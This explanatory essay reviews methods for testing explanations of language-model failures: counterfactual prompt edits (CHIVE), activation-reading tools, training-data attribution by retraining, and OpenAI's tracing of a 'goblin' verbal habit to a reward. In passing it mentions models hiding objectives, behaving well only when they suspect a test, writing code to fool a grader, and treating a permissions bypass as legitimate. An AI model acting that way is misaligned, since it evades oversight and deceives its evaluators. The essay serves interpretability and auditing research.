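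A fair baseline therefore needs the same input text as the tool, plus the model's answers and any explanation it gives. Karvonen and colleagues compared three tools with a baseline that read only the transcript, and found that none of the tools improved predictions of natural behaviour.

### Failure in an easy setting

Pando's models are small and its rules are artificial. The investigator cannot choose which cars to ask about, and a poor result may come from the investigator using a tool's output badly. Zhong and colleagues reply that the failures are still informative, because a method that does poorly with a simple rule and clearly labelled fields is unlikely to work in a real audit. They also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator. The agent tried 78 variants, including new uses of sparse autoencoders, but the best one beat relevance patching by at most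 two points.

The reply is persuasive only where Pando is easier than a real audit. Pando may not be easier for sparse autoencoders, because the ones it used were ready-made for the original Gemma model and might not suit the altered copies. Mixing ordinary text into the training should keep a copy closer to the original, but it did not help the autoencoders.

A more serious difference is that every possible cause in Pando appears in the prompt under its own label. This suits gradient methods, which can add up the scores for the words in each field, so their gains may not carry over to failures with a diffuse cause, such as a user's tone. Tools designed to reveal concepts that the prompt never mentions have less chance to help. A sparse autoencoder that does not reveal whether price or horsepower decided a purchase might still help an auditor discover a hidden objective, as some did in Marks's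 game.

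## Explaining natural behaviours and checking by editing the prompt

In Pando and AuditBench, researchers chose the causes before testing any tool. Nobody knows the cause of an ordinary failure in advance, but an engineer can often find one afterwards by making a counterfactual edit, which means changing one part of the prompt and running the model again. If the failure disappears, the changed part helped cause it.

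Such experiments can also test an explanation, because a good one should help a reader predict how the model will respond to an edited prompt. Yanda Chen and colleagues called this counterfactual simulatability in 2023, and Mayne and colleagues used the same idea to test models' explanations of their decisions. The test measures how useful an explanation is to a particular reader. A correct explanation scores nothing if the reader had already worked out the cause, or if the edit is unrelated to it.

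### Planted hints

The simplest experiments of this kind add a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model's answer changes when researchers remove the hint, the hint mattered and a faithful explanation should mention it. Models often don't. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the open model Qwen3.5-397B mentioned the hint in 38% of the multiple-choice answers that a hint had changed. It never mentioned the hint when the hint was a user's opinion about who was to blame in a personal dispute.

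A fair test also needs cases where the hint made no difference. Karvonen and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to read the same transcripts about disputes and explain each verdict. It attributed all 300 verdicts to the user's opinion, but the opinion had changed only 150 of them.

Each hint test has one obvious candidate cause and one possible effect, so good results may not carry over to more complicated cases. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes a way to train models to give more faithful reasoning. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only two on a more general set of benchmark questions.

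### How CHIVE finds a cause

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to study causes that nobody had planted. AI models in this pipeline look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and run experiments to explain it. The pipeline has four steps: sample, screen, investigate and verify.

In the sampling step, the model under study answers 4,714 prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. One user had asked for an explanation of an animation script that contained this function:

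randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min,

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. The open model Gemma 3 27B said that the result would be from 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of its 30 answers.

In the screening step, Claude Opus 4.6 reads all the responses to a prompt and rates how unexpected the behaviour is. It keeps behaviours that score at least 3 out of 5 and appear in at least 30% of responses. It also writes a yes-or-no question to check whether a single response shows the behaviour. In this example, the question is whether the response misstates the function's range. The question stays fixed so that every experiment measures the same behaviour.

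An agent, also based on Opus 4.6, then investigates by running about 10 to 15 experiments. For each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and a different model answers the fixed question about each response. These are some of the results for randomNum:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
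| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename both, to upper and lower | 57% |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% |
| Add a comment explaining what max and min do | 73% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |

Renaming both parameters cut the errors from 26 of 30 answers to 1. The names apparently led Gemma to treat "max" as the largest possible result, although the function only uses it as a multiplier. Renaming either parameter alone removed most of the errors, so the two names are component causes that produce the failure together.

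In the last step, a judge model checks that each edit changed what the agent said it changed and that the experiments support the written explanation. The pipeline keeps an investigation if its average score over five readings is at least 8 out of 10. An investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the models that run it.

### Measured outcomes as the answer key

Each investigation produces a written explanation and measured outcomes, but Karvonen and colleagues use only the outcomes to score predictions. The explanations are often convincing, but many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. For example, the report on randomNum says the experiments refuted the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug in order to seem helpful, yet asking Gemma to report bugs halved the error rate. Anyone can check the 43% figure by rerunning that experiment, but deciding what it implies about the hypothesis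 takes judgement.

The team also had a model grade explanations directly and found the grades unreliable. Explanations often only nearly matched the tested cause, and longer ones could score higher just by including more guesses.

Each investigation instead yields up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Renaming both parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. Removing the rest of the script changed it by only about six points, so that claim is false. The request to find bugs changed it by 44 points, which is too close to the 30-point threshold to use.

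Leaving out the middle range makes chance errors in the answer key less likely. If a behaviour appears in about half of the responses, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 30 responses is √(2 × 0.25 / 30), or 13 percentage points. An edit with a real effect of 30 points would therefore receive a label less than one time in five.

The false claims are plausible, because they come from hypotheses that the investigator thought worth testing. A model that does not know the result describes each edit, so the wording cannot give the answer away. Three filters then remove unsuitable claims:

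- The cause must be concrete. This excludes cases such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording, which nobody could reasonably predict.
- The result must recur when another agent carries out the edit from its description. About 90% of claims pass.
- The edit must change only one thing. Again, about 90% pass.

For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. After the filters and some balancing of true and false claims, 1,294 remained.

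### What the tools added

Karvonen and colleagues gave each agent, based on Opus 4.8, a transcript and one claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Some agents could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three tools had helped investigators in auditing games. The table gives each agent's AUROC, which is the chance that the agent rates a true claim as more likely than a false one. This is the same measure as the C statistic in the heart study.

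| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Agents did no better with any tool than with the transcript alone, and Gemini did clearly worse with either autoencoder. When the team varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens an agent could inspect with Opus 4.8, the estimated uplift stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The tools also did not help with 1,497 claims about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, or with all 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma. An overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' prompts and settings also produced no uplift.

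The natural language autoencoder's texts usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. The agent received an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three of the 479 true claims (0.6%). When the team checked the texts for every token in the transcripts, the figure was only 1.2%.

Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Alone, they predicted which claims were true with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its score by 0.001, because most of the information they provided was already in the transcript. The resting electrocardiogram likewise added little to the information already available.

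The autoencoder changed the agent's answers, mostly towards predicting that an edit would have no effect. The agent's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so testing only false claims would have made the autoencoder seem useful.

The autoencoder's texts helped the agent in one case and misled it in another. In the first, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The texts repeated this idea throughout the explanation and never mentioned decompilers. The agent correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake without the surrounding code. In the second, Gemma filled in "xqc" as the name of a streaming channel, copying a default value from an unrelated tool. The texts described famous streamers, so the agent wrongly predicted that changing the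 default would make no difference.

It is unclear whether the activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to extract it. A reader's comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the team's post about the study, suggests that many of the behaviours may be simple correlations learned in training, with little intermediate processing for a tool to detect. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing oracles invent details and give vague answers, and that better training improved their capabilities only marginally. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle can learn to ignore a concept that the model represents. The result therefore applies to current tools and does not show that the activations contain nothing useful.

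### Proposing causes and choosing between them

One could defend these tools as mainly a way to suggest hypotheses, which engineers can then test by other means. CHIVE's evaluation would not measure that benefit, because the agent receives a hypothesis and only has to judge it.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore took four case studies Anthropic had published with its natural language autoencoders, including the one about Russian replies. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older models whose training data predated the publication, and asked for their five best hypotheses. They repeated this ten times per model. The table shows how often the published cause was the model's first guess and how often it was among the first three.

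| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first / first three | Opus 4.5: first / first three |
|---|---|---|
| Answering an English prompt in Russian | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Ignoring a calculator's wrong result | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completing a rhyming couplet | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer despite correct reasoning | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

The models proposed these causes without access to activations. However, the researchers wrote the descriptions after learning the answers, so hindsight may have influenced which details they included. A stricter test would use descriptions written before the investigation. Four cases are also too few to support the team's broader expectation that a frontier model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to get approximately the right answer.

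If that expectation is correct, the harder task is to choose between guesses. An engineer can simply test guesses about causes in the prompt, since the 10 to 15 experiments in a CHIVE investigation cost about a dollar in agent fees. Choosing well matters more when each test is expensive, such as when engineers would have to retrain a model to check a claim about its training data. Karvonen and colleagues accept that suggesting hypotheses is valuable in other work, such as scanning many transcripts or finding the hidden quirk of an altered model.

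### Models that predict their own behaviour

A model's written reasoning may not reveal even a simple cause of its behaviour. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

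Karvonen and colleagues tried to improve models' knowledge of their own behaviour by training them on CHIVE's claims about it. The trained models predicted the effects of new prompt edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. But a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did. Qwen had therefore probably learned general facts about its behaviour that any model could learn, rather than how to inspect its own processing.

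The team also trained models to write full explanations. These helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models less accurate, because the explanations were specific and confidently worded but often wrong. How much an explanation helps can therefore depend on how much its reader could have worked out without it.

A later study, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), did find an advantage for a model judging itself. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role. The observer had an average AUROC of 0.907 on tests of whether a response was sycophantic, dishonest or otherwise suspect, while two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored 0.684 and 0.647.

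The size of that gap is hard to interpret, because another outside model scored 0.828 from the transcripts without that training. The two trained outside models may have performed poorly for reasons unrelated to their lack of access to Qwen's internals. An activation oracle scored 0.796, also below a model that only read the transcript. The observer also lost most of its lead when it reasoned before answering. Further training, partly on experiments from the CHIVE pipeline, raised its score with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, about level with an outside model that also reasoned (0.822).

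### Causes that the test leaves out

CHIVE's agents could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because an agent that could intervene would be approximating the experiment it was supposed to predict. The results therefore don't show how well those methods work. The highest score a read-only tool could reach is also unknown, because some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

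Intervening on a model's activations can show where a known cause takes effect, which editing the prompt alone cannot. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) told two models that the person describing a personal dilemma was in the wrong. This lowered one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but only 113 of the 500 responses they inspected acknowledged the suggestion. The team compared the model's word-by-word probabilities for the same fixed response with and without the suggestion, then trained a small network to reproduce the difference by editing the model's activations. The most influential edits were often at the question itself and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation. Activation patching in the original models confirmed that these positions carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. The researchers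 used the method to trace how a cause they had planted worked, not to discover an unknown cause.

The answer key in CHIVE covers only causes in the prompt. An explanation of which training examples made Gemma rely on the parameter names, or which internal components use those names, could be correct without helping anyone predict the effect of editing the prompt.

The test also leaves out many kinds of failure. A failure that appears in one response in a hundred cannot pass the screening step, even if it is dangerous. The pipeline also discards investigations whose experiments do not support a clear explanation, much as the verbal autopsy researchers excluded poorly documented deaths. Repeating the test on all 4,433 claims removed the later filters but not these two exclusions. CHIVE's results may therefore not generalize well to failures that are rare or have several interacting causes.

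### A proxy for questions that no experiment can settle

Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions by editing the prompt and seeing what happens, so nobody needs an interpretability tool for them. Developers need these tools most when they cannot run a decisive experiment. For example, a model may behave well only because it suspects that it is being tested, without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore use a proxy, a set of similar questions with answers they can check. If a tool succeeds on the proxy, researchers would have some reason to trust it where nobody can check its answers, while failure is a bad sign for harder cases. Neel Nanda also argues for testable proxy tasks in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

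The argument depends on how closely the proxy resembles the real questions. Samuel Marks, a co-author of the study, called it a fair test in a comment on the team's post, and said the result had lowered his opinion of the tools' usefulness and reliability. But he did not consider it a test of the strongest case for interpretability. To find out whether a model refrains from serious harm only because it recognises a test, researchers would need a convincing scenario in which it could, for instance, kill someone. Such a scenario is very hard to build, so a tool that detected the model's suspicion might be useful. CHIVE favours methods that rely on inputs and outputs, because investigators found every cause in it by editing the prompt.

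The behaviours in CHIVE are also simpler than many that concern developers, such as writing code to fool a grader. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviours may have clearer internal representations, which would make the tools more useful. That is possible, but the study provides no evidence for it.

Developers also use the tools to say what a model believed, for example that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Such a claim about an internal state is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought otherwise. The claim therefore implies a prediction about behaviour, and CHIVE's results give little reason to trust such predictions when they rest on activation-reading tools alone.

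The distinction is becoming more important in practice. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Its investigations often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" or which parts of the context drove its decision. CHIVE directly tests only the second question, and there the transcript alone was as informative as the transcript plus a tool. Yet most case studies in system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model, do not show what an investigator could have concluded from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues recommend separating what the transcript shows from what only the tool revealed.

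## Retraining to test explanations that blame the training data

The direct way to test an explanation that blames the training data is to train a second model without the suspected documents. If the first model learned the behaviour from those documents, the second should not show it. Editing a prompt cannot test this kind of explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues used retraining to confirm why some AuditBench models invented users' replies.

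In leave-one-out retraining, researchers remove one training example, retrain the model and measure how its output changes. Removing one example from a large dataset rarely changes the output much, so they also remove groups, such as every document from one website, or train on many random subsets. Removing a group requires a control model trained without the same amount of randomly chosen data, because a smaller dataset can itself change behaviour.

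### Differences between training runs

Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same data can produce different models. Suppose the calendar assistant enters the wrong month in 60% of test requests, and a model retrained without American dates does so in 45%. If the failure rates of otherwise identical runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 14 points (√2 × 10), so the 15-point fall could easily be chance. With eight runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages drops to 5 points, and the same fall would be fairly strong evidence that removing the American dates reduced the failures.

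In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured this random variation by training models on random subsets of a dataset, using several seeds (numbers that fix the random choices) for each subset. They then divided the variance between seeds by the variance between subsets. The median ratio was 0.19 and 0.39 for two small language models but 3.43 for an image classifier, whose outputs therefore depended more on the seed than on the training subset.

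Single examples have even smaller effects. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of each of 50 training sequences on GPT-2. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one sequence. Runs with the same seed shared their starting weights and data order, which cancels some of the random variation.

Averaging over training runs can also hide an effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives a small regression example in which removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. Similarly, a document might make an occasional run go badly wrong without affecting a typical one.

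A developer may care only about the particular model that failed. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, distinguish how a new model would usually behave if trained without certain data from how this specific model would have behaved. Answering the second question requires retraining with the original seed, so that only the data changes. The answer might not hold for the next model the developer trains.

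### Predicting the effect of removal

Since retraining is expensive, researchers have developed ways to predict its result. An influence function does this in four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the model's loss on the output to be explained, which shows how small changes to the weights would make that output more or less likely.
2. Calculate the same gradient for a training example, which shows how the example pushes the weights.
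3. Adjust for the curvature of the training loss, because the rest of the data holds some combinations of weights in place more firmly than others.
4. Multiply the results to get a score.

In symbols,

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L is the loss, q is the output, z is the training example and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature. A positive score predicts that removing z would make the output less likely. The Hessian is far too large to calculate for a language model, so methods such as EK-FAC and TRAK approximate it. The simplest methods ignore it and compare the two gradients directly.

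The formula assumes that training has found a single best set of weights. This is realistic for simple models, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) found that predicted and actual effects matched closely for logistic regression on handwritten digits. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, treats influence as the response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it.

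A datamodel learns the effects of data from retraining itself. Researchers train many models on random subsets, record the output of interest and fit a weight τᵢ for each training example i, so that

predicted output for a subset = Σ τᵢ, summed over the examples in the subset.

In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues predicted model outputs from the subset of an image dataset used for training. For each new subset, they averaged the outputs of 100 models trained on it, and the predictions matched these averages almost perfectly. TRAK, introduced in 2023, estimates the weight of each training example from the gradients of a few trained models, which avoids most of the retraining.

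Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, works backwards through a training run with a fixed seed. At each update, it uses the chain rule to calculate how the weight given to each example affected the final output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the examples.

### The linear datamodeling score

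Researchers commonly judge these methods by the linear datamodeling score. They train a model on each of several random subsets of the data, then rank the subsets by the model's actual output and by the output the method predicts. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, averaged over many test outputs. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

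In an invented example, an attribution method gives four sources of training text these weights for the calendar error: American news 40, American email 25, British news −10 and computer code 10. Engineers train several models on each of four pairs of sources and average the error rates within each pair.

| Training sources | Predicted error rate | Actual error rate | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
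|---|---|---|---|---|
| American news, American email | 65% | 58% | 1 | 1 |
| American email, code | 35% | 33% | 2 | 3 |
| American news, British news | 30% | 41% | 3 | 2 |
| British news, code | 0% | 6% | 4 | 4 |

With M subsets and a difference dᵢ between the two ranks of subset i, the score is

1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (M(M² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8.

Four subsets are too few for a reliable test, because a random ranking would score at least 0.8 one time in six. The score also ignores the size of the predictions. If every predicted rate were ten times too small, the score would still be 0.8, but an engineer relying on those predictions would underestimate the benefit of removing the American text.

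Random variation between runs lowers the score even for a perfect method. If λ is the ratio of variances that Vary and colleagues measured and R is the number of seeds per subset, then

expected correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

This formula is for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but Vary and colleagues found that the two kinds of correlation differ little in practice. At the image classifier's ratio of 3.43, a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. Vary and colleagues show how to estimate the noise from as few as two seeds and correct for it. Their correction reproduced the usual five-seed score with a fifth to a half of the retraining.

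MAGIC avoids the problem by fixing the seed. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B during instruction tuning. Existing methods scored about 0.25 for the classifier and no better than guessing for Gemma-2B. MAGIC's scores fell as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, because it extrapolates linearly from the full dataset. The documents an engineer suspects usually share a topic or style, so removing them may also have a larger and less linear effect than removing the random subsets used in these tests.

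### Planting data and looking for it

Another way to test attribution is to plant data that causes a behaviour and check whether a method finds it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could not have learned these facts from any other data. For a fact stated in N documents, they measured what fraction of those documents appeared in a method's top N results.

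As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test question reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero. A simple word-matching search did well throughout because the invented functions had distinctive names.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the usual loss. Its gradient for a token shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so once a model has learned a fact well, the words that state it barely affect the score. When they used a different loss and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, one simple gradient method improved from 0.01 to 1.00. The new loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts. The team removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained with eight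 seeds, and accuracy fell by 40% when TRAK used the new loss, compared with 8% when it used the usual one.

Attribution is also harder when harmless data resembles the planted data. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Attribution methods did substantially worse when the ordinary data included safe replies to harmful requests. No method was best at every task in the benchmark, and simpler tools such as safety classifiers sometimes did as well or better. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) planted examples in which a trigger word changed the sentiment of the reply. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the planted and clean examples were so similar, but a method that used the model's internal representations found almost all of the planted examples.

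### When several sources teach the same thing

Outside such experiments, a model may also have learned a fact from documents that don't state it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or a fact. When they removed sentences that used words such as "anymore" and "ever" in their usual negative contexts, the largest model's accuracy on that pattern fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

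Facts were much harder to remove. For each fact the model had learned from Wikipedia, the team deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one half, unless that name was very common. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested, and the filtered model lost only 261 of these. Some sentences may have escaped the filter, and the team used only one seed, but models can also infer facts from related ones, for example by guessing a person's birthplace from their surname.

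Sindlinger and colleagues also examined facts that did depend on the deleted sentences. Of the ten Wikipedia sentences that influence functions ranked highest, at most 26% stated both halves of the fact. Many of the others mentioned only one half. Some of these may have contributed, so counting them all as errors could understate how well influence functions work.

Fine-tuning data can be just as redundant. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful. They trained 12 models for each way of filtering the data. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the rate, and training on a random 5% reached it. But removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost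 55%.

Redundancy means that the apparent effect of a source depends on what else is in the data. Suppose two websites each teach the calendar assistant American dates:

| Websites in the training data | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| A only | 60% |
| B only | 60% |
| Both | 62% |

Removing website A from the full dataset lowers the error rate by 2 points, but adding it to data with neither website raises the rate by 55. Together the two websites raise it by 57 points. Adding up the effects of removing each website would underestimate their joint effect at 4 points, and adding up the effects of including each one alone would overestimate it at 110. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this overestimate for near-duplicate examples, whose effect is counted twice when their influence scores are summed.

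Training on random halves of the data can reveal the effect of a single source, since that source will be missing about half the time. This stops working when many sources teach the same thing. With ten such sources, only about one random half in a thousand would omit all ten. Engineers therefore need to find these sources and remove them together.

### Cost and small stand-ins

Even the linear datamodeling score can require hundreds of training runs, which Jiao and colleagues consider infeasible for larger language models. MAGIC makes its predictions without retraining, but explaining each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. Retraining takes less computation if the suspected data comes from a late stage of training, because engineers can restart from a copy of the model saved before that stage.

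Another option is to retrain a smaller model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets and checked whether the datasets that produced high or low losses in small models did the same in large ones. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally tracked those of models with 760 million, despite using 175 times less computing power. They could do so even on tasks where the smaller models did no better than guessing. The smallest models used 370 times less computing power than the large ones, and their losses tracked poorly on two of the six test sets.

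These comparisons concern how well models predict text, so they may not apply to a failure that appears only in large models. Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples of bad advice differed between model families and sizes. It is reasonable to test an explanation first on a small model that fails in the same way. But if the small model never fails that way, retraining it without the suspect data cannot show whether removing the data prevents the failure.

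### What a negative result refutes

Suppose engineers remove every document they can find with American dates, train eight models on the remaining data, and see the same error rate as in the controls. If the estimate is precise, this result refutes the claim that the error depended on those documents, at least for this kind of model and training. Deleting them is therefore unlikely to fix the error.

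The documents may still have caused the error in the original model, even if another source produced it after they were removed. The engineers can check this by training a model on a dataset that includes the documents but no other suspected source. If the error appears, the documents are enough to produce it in that setting. If it does not, the explanation becomes less likely, although the documents might still contribute in combination with something else.

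The engineers may also have removed the wrong unit of data, such as whole documents instead of short passages. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a small model that produced toxic text. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Much of the influence came from short passages within the documents, and suppressing about 2% of tokens during training cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. An engineer who had stopped after the first result might have wrongly concluded that the training data wasn't the cause.

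If researchers used an attribution method to select the documents, a negative retraining result may mean only that they tested the wrong ones. Matlin and colleagues therefore recommend checking the method against small retrained models before rejecting the hypothesis that the training data caused the failure.

A positive result does not show which property of the removed documents caused the error, because removing documents removes all their properties at once. Sindlinger and colleagues found that their filtered models correctly answered some questions that the full model got wrong. They suggest that deleting sentences about Warsaw, for instance, could help a model name Prague as the Czech capital by weakening a competing answer. To test whether the date format itself causes the calendar error, engineers could keep the American documents and rewrite only the dates, changing "03/04" to "March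 4". If the error disappears, the format caused it, rather than something else about American text.

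## Failures of deployed models that were traced to a cause

Developers have published several accounts of failures in their own models and the causes they found, but these accounts rarely include a retraining experiment. The strongest evidence in them comes from engineers making a failure appear by introducing the suspected cause, or stopping it by removing that cause. Inspecting the training data gives weaker evidence, because it can show that a model trained on suspicious examples but not that the model would have behaved well without them. Correlation is weaker still, because it shows only that the failure was more common where the suspected cause was present. One incident can involve several claims with evidence of different strengths, so each claim needs its own grade.

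### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its metaphors and asked colleagues to include them in a check of its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the increase did not look especially alarming, and that the company investigated again only after GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often.

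Mentions of goblins clustered among ChatGPT users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere ((66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5)). This counts against one possible explanation, that the model had picked up a general internet fashion, because the mentions should then have appeared fairly evenly across responses. The prompt could explain part of the habit, but a third of the mentions came from responses without it.

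OpenAI therefore examined the training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by these words would have done so in about half.

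Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks. But answers with goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was for playfulness. A counterfactual edit that replaces "goblin" with an ordinary word and rescores the otherwise unchanged answer could separate the effect of the word from the effect of the playfulness. OpenAI does not report this test. The result would matter for the fix, because a reward for general playfulness could produce another verbal habit once the goblins were gone. OpenAI found that the model also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often.

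The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it could not directly explain mentions of goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The company concluded that the habit had spread from answers given with the prompt to answers given without it. It suggested that the model's own answers mentioning goblins had become examples for later training, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing the words. The parallel rise fits this account, but anything else in training that encouraged creature metaphors both with and without the prompt would have produced it too.

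In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 fell. Retiring the personality removed a system prompt but left the model's weights unchanged, so it tested whether the prompt brought out goblin mentions, not whether training with the reward had caused them. If ChatGPT had been producing 1,000 goblin mentions a day, 667 of them from the Nerdy personality, retiring it would have left roughly 333 regardless of what had happened in training.

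OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 had, so the habit did not depend on the personality's prompt. This increase does not rule out the reward as the cause, because GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data still mentioned goblins, and a model can pick up a habit from another model's answers. It is also not strong evidence that the reward was the cause, since a habit with an unrelated cause would also have continued without the personality.

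For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress mentions of goblins, and published a command that removes the instruction. Anyone can use the command to measure how well the instruction works, but not to find out where the habit came from. OpenAI does not report the decisive experiment, which would be to train otherwise identical models with and without the Nerdy reward, using several seeds, and count the mentions of creatures in their ordinary answers.

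### Russian replies and a repeated wrong answer

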